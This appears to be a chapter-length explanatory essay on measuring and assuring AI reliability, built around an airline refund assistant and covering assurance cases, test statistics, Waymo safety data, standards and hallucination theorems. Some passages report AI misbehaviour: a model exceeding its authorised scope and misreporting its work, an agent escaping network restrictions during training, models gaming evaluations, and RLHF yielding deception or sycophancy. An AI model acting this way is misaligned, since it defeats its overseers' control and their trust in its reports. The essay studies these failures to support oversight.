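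There is less evidence about how long checking takes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but needed more time. Those doctors used the model to work out their own answers, so the trial does not show how long it takes to check a finished refund. If a proper check took two minutes, checking 1,000 requests a day would take about 33 hours of work. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take about eight hours, but a clerk could hardly open the booking in 30 seconds.

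The airline can save time by reviewing only doubtful cases. In the earlier example, a confidence score flagged 150 requests that contained 90 of the 96 failures. If staff review the assistant's answers to those requests and catch 80% of the errors, they miss 18. With the 6 failures the score did not flag, 24 remain. This is slightly worse than the 19 left after reviewing all 1,000, but it takes 5 hours instead of 33.

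How the software presents a case also matters. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also helps. The refund software could show the booking and the relevant rule side by side, and have the clerk select the fare type before it reveals the assistant's choice.

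To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the airline can add known mistakes to their queue and remove them before any money moves. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted mistakes have to resemble the ones the assistant makes, because a clerk who notices a wrong total may still miss a wrong fare type.

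## Deciding whether the system is dependable enough to use

Someone at the airline has to decide whether the refund assistant may send real money. That person will have test results, proofs about parts of the code, spending caps and staff audits to consider. Each of these can look good while the system as a whole still has a gap. Industries where failures kill people have long looked for such gaps by writing an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

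### Building an assurance case

When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Context matters because the same assistant might be acceptable for handling ordinary cancellations but not bereavement claims.

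An assurance case starts with a claim that could be proved false. For the refund assistant, the claim might be that with this version of the model, the present refund policy and staff handling doubtful cases, at most one request in 10,000 leads to a wrong payment. The writers break this into narrower claims that together imply it. Each narrower claim needs evidence, and the writers also record their reasons for doubting it.

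| Narrower claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rules match the airline's policy | Staff reviewed every rule | An exception may be missing |
| The software around the model enforces the rules | Proofs and tests of the code | The real payment system may behave differently from the one in the proof |
| The model rarely misreads a message or a fare type | Staff audited 30,000 requests and found no wrong payment | The auditors may misread the same messages |
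| Future requests will resemble the audited ones | Staff check a sample every week | A storm, a new fare or a model update |

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the model rarely misreads a message. A program cannot easily check this, so the evidence comes from clerks, who probably make mistakes far more often than once in 10,000 cases. Two clerks could judge each message separately, before seeing the assistant's answer, and discuss the cases where they disagree. The airline could also narrow the main claim by sending every bereavement request to staff.

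This weakness would have been harder to see in a spreadsheet of test scores, which does not connect the scores to the decision. But an assurance case can also make a bad decision look well justified. The people who write it usually want to release the system, and the format does not prevent them from leaving out a doubt. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore try to refute the argument.

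### How many trials a claim needs

The audit in the table covers 30,000 requests for a reason. If the true rate of wrong payments is p, the chance that n independent requests contain none is (1 − p)^n. The airline needs a test that an assistant with a rate of one in 10,000 would seldom pass. If it accepts a 5% chance of such an assistant passing by luck, then

(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

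At 1,000 requests a day, this takes a month. If the airline wants to allow one wrong payment during the test, it has to include the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

With p = 0.0001, n is about 47,400. In both cases, "95% confidence" means that an assistant at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, not that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

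An assistant that is good enough can also fail the test. One that makes a wrong payment every 20,000 requests on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 requests without a wrong payment. The last column of the table shows how low an assistant's rate must be for a 90% chance of passing.

| Wrong payments allowed | Requests needed | Rate needed to pass 90% of the time |
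|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 285,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 1 in 89,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 1 in 44,000 |

A longer test that tolerates a few failures is therefore more likely to pass an assistant that is only moderately better than the target. The airline has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 30,000 requests and extends the test to 47,400 only because it finds one wrong payment. An assistant exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

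These numbers assume that the requests are independent and that the auditors find every wrong payment. Five hundred claims from the same storm may all depend on one rule, which would make them closer to one trial than to 500. If the auditors find only 80% of wrong payments, the airline needs about 37,500 requests in which they find none.

Testing the assistant and its checks separately would not save the airline time if it waited for the assistant to make mistakes naturally. If the assistant proposes 96 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, the checks must miss no more than about one in 96. To show this with 95% confidence, the airline needs about 290 wrong proposals, all of which the checks catch. The assistant would take about 30,000 requests to produce that many, no fewer than the airline would need to test the assistant and checks together. Planting mistakes would be quicker, but the test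 is valid only if they resemble real ones.

### Failure rates too low for any test

The same calculation gives three billion hours without a failure for aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take about 340,000 years to complete those hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 340 years. If engineers find and correct a fault, the system has changed and the count starts again.

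In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined ways to estimate very low failure rates without an impractical amount of testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers remove faults, but they still need far more testing than anyone can do. Redundant programs would need much less if engineers could multiply their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would then fail together about once in a billion hours. But this calculation requires the programs to fail independently, which no experiment can establish at such low rates.

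Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with evidence. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half. An assistant that has handled 30,000 requests without a wrong payment has only an even chance of handling the next 30,000 without one. The airline would need nine months without a wrong payment to have a 90% chance of a tenth.

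An assessor who knows that the designers were careful may start from a more favourable belief. But the claim then depends on how well the evidence about the design supports that belief, and the test adds little. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Testing can support a claim at the airline's target but not at one in a billion, so claims at that level have to rely on simple designs, proofs and verified backup systems.

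### What an update does to old evidence

A month of testing supports a claim only about the system tested. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that every software update or change in the conditions of use may invalidate earlier experience. If the refund assistant's supplier released a new model each week, each version would handle 7,000 requests. A week without wrong payments would show only that their rate was below about one in 2,300 requests.

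Conventional software has a milder form of this problem, because a programmer who changes the wording of the confirmation can often show that the payment code is untouched. Nobody can show that retraining a language model has left the way it handles payments unchanged.

The airline can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on the 30,000 audited requests, which takes hours instead of a month. This works well for requests that arrive complete in one message. In a conversation, the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so the recorded second message may not fit the new version's reply. The old requests also become less useful as a test if developers use them to improve the assistant, because it may then do better on them than on new ones. They also include no requests about a fare that the airline introduced last week.

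### Driverless cars

No other learned system that can kill people has as much published field data as the driverless car, and engineers calculated in advance how much they would need. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. The zero-failure formula gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

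without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles on its own in six years.

Cars that are as safe as human drivers will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. This takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. At the human death rate, the test fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even further. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers' injury rate.

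Koopman calls the RAND calculation dated. Ladkin (2025), replying to him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, wrote that the questions and calculations had not aged, though he was disappointed that the RAND report cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini. Koopman and Ladkin disagree less than it seems, because Koopman's objections concern what a mileage total can prove even when it is large enough.

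Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the RAND figure, but it does not complete the test. According to *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car and falling into the path of another vehicle. If that death counts, a fleet needs at least 435 million miles to show that it matches the national rate. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

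For less severe crashes the evidence is much stronger. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The percentages in the bottom row imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even the top of that range is 85% below the human figure.

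### How Waymo makes the comparison

Choosing what to count is harder than the arithmetic. Waymo takes its crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, regardless of who was at fault. It builds the human benchmark from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, where its taxis do much of their driving, so it weights the benchmark towards the areas where they drive most.

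It also compares crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the traffic estimates count the miles both vehicles drove. A company's fleet usually contributes only one of the vehicles in a collision. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

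Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it.

The human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 across its five regions. Most of the difference between a 65% reduction in Los Angeles and a 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the human benchmark. This supports Koopman's point that the benchmark is hard to determine and that a company has an incentive to choose one that makes its system look safer.

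An outside check reduces that worry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body backed by American insurers, reports on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

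The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may explain part of the gap between its San Francisco result and the institute's, though the two also counted different kinds of crashes over different periods. The institute still depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

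Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mainly demonstrate automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a modern car. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are now, which is what matters to a city deciding whether to admit the cars.

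Waymo's record also covers a narrow range of conditions, and more miles of the same kind would not widen it. The company's cities have little snow, and the comparison covers only surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incident in Phoenix. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets were little help with that decision. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it is a better measure of the company's overall record than of the version on the road today.

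Waymo could collect crash data only after putting its cars on the road. It calls this data "retrospective validation" and bases the decision to deploy on a safety case and a formal review against acceptance criteria. The airline would also have to decide before it had data from real use, though on a smaller scale, with a few weeks of trials on copied requests before the first real payment.

If it then compares the assistant with its clerks, it will run into the reporting problem too. Staff audit the assistant's payments but learn of many of the clerks' mistakes only when a customer complains, so the clerks will look better than they are.

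### What standards ask for

Safety standards for conventional software assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A trained network has no such code, so standards bodies have begun to describe what evidence could replace this tracing.

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, extending existing vehicle safety standards to components that use AI. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, show that their data cover the conditions in which the car will drive, test the result, set out an assurance argument and keep monitoring the component in use. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

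ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in industrial and other safety equipment. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements for a product to meet. It sorts AI technology by whether it can meet existing safety standards. Some can meet them as they stand, some need additional measures, and for some no known measures are enough. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

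The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The agency asks for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training process and how well the trained model generalises within a defined range of operation. The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that act without human oversight. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning such guidance into formal specifications.

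All three documents suit a component with a defined job. The airline could follow much of this guidance for a small classifier that picks out bereavement claims, because it can describe the inputs, collect representative examples and test the finished network. A general-purpose language model has no defined range of operation, and the airline cannot check what the training data covers. None of the documents provides a way to certify such a model for every use. An assessor could at most examine the complete refund assistant, with its checks and limits, for the one job it does.

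Another kind of standard applies to organisations. The approach to managing risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, which sets out how a company should manage its work on AI. A certificate under that standard is evidence of an orderly process, but it contains no failure rate for any model, so the airline could not use it in place of its 30,000 requests.

### Release decisions at the frontier

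*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies developing the most capable models should be able to explain why each model is safe enough to develop or deploy, and recommends safety cases as one way to do so. Development here includes both training and later adjustments, so the question of whether a model is safe enough can arise long before any customer uses it.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, for reasons that also matter for agents such as the refund assistant. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet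 the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on describing its work to the user.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had improved in another respect by becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task, but that OpenAI found it hard to make an agent push through obstacles without also making it exceed its permissions. An airline would face this trade-off if it replaced its assistant's model with a more persistent one. The new model might complete more refunds, but it might also respond to a blocked payment by looking for another way to send it. A test that counted only correct refunds would favour the new model. The airline would also need trials in which the right action is to stop, again scored from the payment system's records.

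The decision shows that internal tests can stop a commercially important release. It is harder to tell how good the tests were, because the press reports include neither the rate at which the model exceeded its scope nor the rate OpenAI would have accepted. Without those rates, an outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI's threshold was strict or whether earlier models met it easily. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. A published safety case would have to state what threshold OpenAI had chosen and why.

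OpenAI also halted work on models that were still in training. On 20 September an agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around its network restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint reports that the company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

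Only OpenAI can assess whether the condition for resuming, "further precautions", has been met. A safety case for the next training run would have to name the precautions, give evidence that they work against an agent looking for gaps, and explain why stopping after two and a half hours would be soon enough.

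## Why experts say there is no firm fix yet

Expert bodies agree that current methods make AI systems fail less often, but still too often for critical work. Researchers disagree about why, and therefore about what would fix it.

### What expert bodies report

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains". It also found that systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and hallucinations less likely. But even a model's developers often cannot explain its behaviour, predict particular failures or show that they will not happen.

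The report reaches a similar conclusion about safeguards against harmful output. Attacks on them succeed less often than before but still work fairly often, sometimes because a user rewords a request or splits it into smaller steps. Tools for verifying a model's safety rely on assumptions, and the models they apply to rarely perform as well as others. The report suggests layering several safeguards, which helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

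The statement about critical domains gives no failure rate, so it can't be tested as precisely as the airline's target. The evidence also dates from before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR has since measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is a large improvement, but critical work requires a failure rate far below one in five.

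The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether they expected a solution soon. Around 60% disagreed "that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved", according to a report by a panel of 24 researchers published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Factuality here means not stating falsehoods, and trustworthiness also includes robustness, being understandable to people and respecting human values.

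The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them mainly from universities, and they could choose which topics to answer questions about. The survey gave no date for "soon", and 59% considered trustworthiness ill-defined, so it is unclear what solving it would mean. On factuality, the pessimists have been right so far. The panel noted that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA test questions correctly. In tests published in February 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still answered fewer than half correctly, and even Gemini 3 Pro answered more than a quarter wrongly.

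### A proof that every model errs somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of errors. They treat a task as a function f that gives one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on even one input. They consider only computable functions, which a computer program can work out for every input in finite time. A language model is such a function if it always gives the same output for the same input.

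The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models each answer the same three yes-or-no questions. We can invent a task where the right answer to the first question is the opposite of the first model's answer, the right answer to the second is the opposite of the second model's, and so on down the diagonal of a table of their answers.

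| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer in the invented task | no | yes | no |

Every model now gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an endless list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. More training does not help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row. If answers can be any text, we can choose the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. The third model is then wrong on the third question and every later one, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

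A single model fails every question of an even simpler task, which is to give any answer except the one that model gives. The task is computable because another program can run the model and change its output. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own errors by checking itself, because the model and its self-check together form one program, and the same argument applies to that program. It also applies to a group of models that vote.

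### What the proof leaves open

Under the theorem, every model errs on some task, but that task may differ from model to model. Every computable task has a program that never errs on it, namely the one that computes the correct answers. If the airline could write its refund policy completely as rules, a conventional program could apply them without a mistake. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not cover a model that receives information about the task from outside its training examples, such as from a database or programmed rules.

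A later restatement, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), claims that a model of any size will hallucinate on some queries. The paper acknowledges that its proof needs a source of right answers outside the set of models it considers. Without this premise the proof fails, because a set containing every computable function would include the function that gives the right answers, and that function would never hallucinate.

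Xu and colleagues also identify tasks that are too large for current models, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only A and B. For n = 100, the list has more than 10^30 entries, and a language model's computing time does not grow fast enough with input length to produce such lists. A conventional program would not finish this task either, so the example has little bearing on refunds.

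A model can avoid false statements by abstaining. But Xu and colleagues define f's output as the only correct one, so "I don't know" usually counts as an error. If it were always acceptable, a program that said nothing else would never err, and the theorem would be false. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that a useful model must eventually answer a question it has not seen, and that it will then be wrong in some possible world. The airline's assistant, however, only needs to be right about refunds in the actual world.

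### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the failures people see in practice. They argue that infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose a machine draws positive whole numbers, and the number i comes up with probability 1/2^i. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the machine draws one of them only about once in a million draws.

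They prove that a model's probability of error can be brought as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers. It stores the training questions up to a certain length, each with its answer, and looks up every new question. If it has not stored the question, it returns an empty reply. This works if

- the training questions come from the same source as the questions in use
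- every stored answer is acceptable
- there is enough training data.

The last condition is impossible to meet in practice because it requires the program's data to include practically every possible question up to a length that users rarely exceed. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend using the program. They also show that without assumptions about how language works, no method can work with much less data in the worst case.

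Neither theorem is of much direct use to an engineer, but the second does counter the first. Diagonalisation sets no minimum error rate, so it cannot rule out the airline's target of one wrong payment in 10,000. The statistical theory of hallucination does set a minimum, but only for calibrated base models. Xu and colleagues claim more than they proved when they call it a "direct corollary" that language models need outside aids before anyone uses them automatically for safety-critical decisions. The advice is sensible, but the support for it comes from measured error rates.

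A low probability of error is reassuring only if the inputs arrive by chance, not if an attacker chooses them.

### Whether to build reasoning in

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, thinks that making current kinds of AI models larger will not make them reliable. In June 2025 d'Avila Garcez wrote that their tendency to misinform "can't be solved with gradual improvements over time", and in an article after the release of GPT-5 saw growing evidence that "scaling up isn't delivering the required reliability". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that learned models need explicit reasoning built in.

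The argument is that a network learns which outputs are likely, and small errors in its calculations build up over a long chain of reasoning. By contrast, a rule such as "if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C" applies equally to towers, numbers and planets, and works as well at the thousandth step as at the first. D'Avila Garcez proposes a cycle in which developers partly train a network, extract rules from its behaviour, check and correct them, and put them back into the network before training it further.

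Some of these claims have not held up. The article on GPT-5 also described improvements as "plateauing", but the leading score on AA-Omniscience, the test of expert knowledge, rose from 33 to 44 between spring and September 2026. The June article claimed that neurosymbolic AI should "never hallucinate", but Amazon's logic-based checker accepted some wrong answers. The narrower claim that scaling had not made AI reliable enough is still consistent with Princeton's measurements up to mid-2026.

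D'Avila Garcez concedes that the approach is easiest in niche areas with clearly defined rules. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs*, which also supports hybrids, leaves open whether such systems can cope with truly new fields or "require hand-engineered symbolic scaffolds for each domain". If each domain needs its own scaffold, an airline could build one for refunds, but nobody could build one for every request a general assistant receives.

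Many researchers expect symbolic methods to matter. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current AI was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Neither question was about reliability, and respondents answered before an OpenAI language model reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematical olympiad without a symbolic checker. When asked what would improve factuality, 73% called research on new neural network designs important and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools, so many must have considered both important.

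The opposing view relies on Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that general methods with more computing power beat systems built on human knowledge. If the same applies to reliability, developers should keep improving the models and let the errors decline. If each new generation halved the refund assistant's 96 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, the assistant would meet its target after seven generations. This assumes that systematic errors fall as fast as random ones, but a better model would still apply an outdated deadline if nobody had updated the policy it reads.

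Sutton's lesson is also a weaker argument against solution checkers than against other symbolic parts. It concerns human knowledge of how to solve a problem, such as which chess positions are strong. A checker contains only the conditions a solution must meet. Chess programs that work out their own strategy still have the rules of the game written into them.

### Reliability as a separate goal

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of agents, take a third position. They and their co-authors argue that developers have to measure and improve reliability separately from capability, whether or not a system has a symbolic part. Rabanser and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "improving capability does not automatically improve reliability". They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most frequently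 mentioned concern about AI.

They reply to the objection that an agent that is always right is also reliable by saying that current agents are far from always right. But the objection has some force even below perfection, because high enough accuracy brings consistency. If an agent's average accuracy a is at least one half, its outcome consistency cannot be below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is only 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.9996 at 99.99%.

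High accuracy does not limit how much harm a single error can do. An agent that handles 9,999 requests correctly could still delete a booking database on the next one. A high score on one set of requests also doesn't show how the agent will cope with other wordings or failing tools. Both problems will still apply when accuracy is high, so they are better reasons to treat reliability as a separate goal than the low accuracy of today's agents.

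The Princeton study does not include GPT-6 Astra or other models released since summer 2026, so it cannot show whether the newest models have closed the gap. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions, suggests they have not.

### Nobody can write the complete specification

All three positions depend on comparing a system's behaviour with some standard. A symbolic checker needs rules, training needs a signal that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and an evaluator needs an answer key. In open-ended work, nobody can supply any of these completely.

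The theorists use assumptions to avoid the problem of determining which answers are correct. Xu and colleagues work in an invented formal world because nobody has a formal definition of correctness for the real one. Suzuki and colleagues assume that each question maps to a set of acceptable answers, but add that "we will never know the map completely". Even their program that memorises answers needs someone to provide acceptable ones.

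Suppose the airline expands its refund assistant into a travel assistant that has to "sort out" trips disrupted by a storm. The best solution for a customer may depend on whether she has a wedding to attend, a child travelling alone or a visa about to expire. If 20 such yes-or-no facts matter, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. At one minute each, a clerk would need roughly nine working years to write down what the assistant should do. General rules would shorten the list, but they would need exceptions, and they would always omit some relevant fact that nobody had thought of.

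Human clerks also work without a complete specification, and the airline relies on them to use common sense and to ask when they are unsure. So a system can be acceptable without complete verification, but a model may not fill the gaps as a clerk would. The airline can only have people judge a sample of the model's decisions, and a sample provides little evidence about rare situations.

Developers can also try to learn the specification from people's judgments instead of writing it, but the learned specification is then another model that someone has to check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as effective for teaching beneficial behaviour but warns that too much of it can make a model deceptive or sycophantic, because the model learns to win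 approval. People also disagree about what a good answer is, and no method of balancing their views is generally accepted.

A partial specification is more dependable. A rule that no refund may exceed the fare is useful even if the airline cannot define a good travel plan. But a system can follow every written rule and still fail the customer, for instance by rebooking someone travelling to a wedding on the cheapest permitted flight, even though it arrives after the ceremony.

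Greater capability can make these gaps more dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at finding loopholes in their evaluations and now often distinguish a test from real use. A stronger system that is trying to get a high score may find a gap in its instructions that a weaker one might never find, and may do so before its developers do. Some researchers in AAAI's survey therefore suggested that the field concentrate on risk and mitigation instead of trying to "solve" factuality and trustworthiness.
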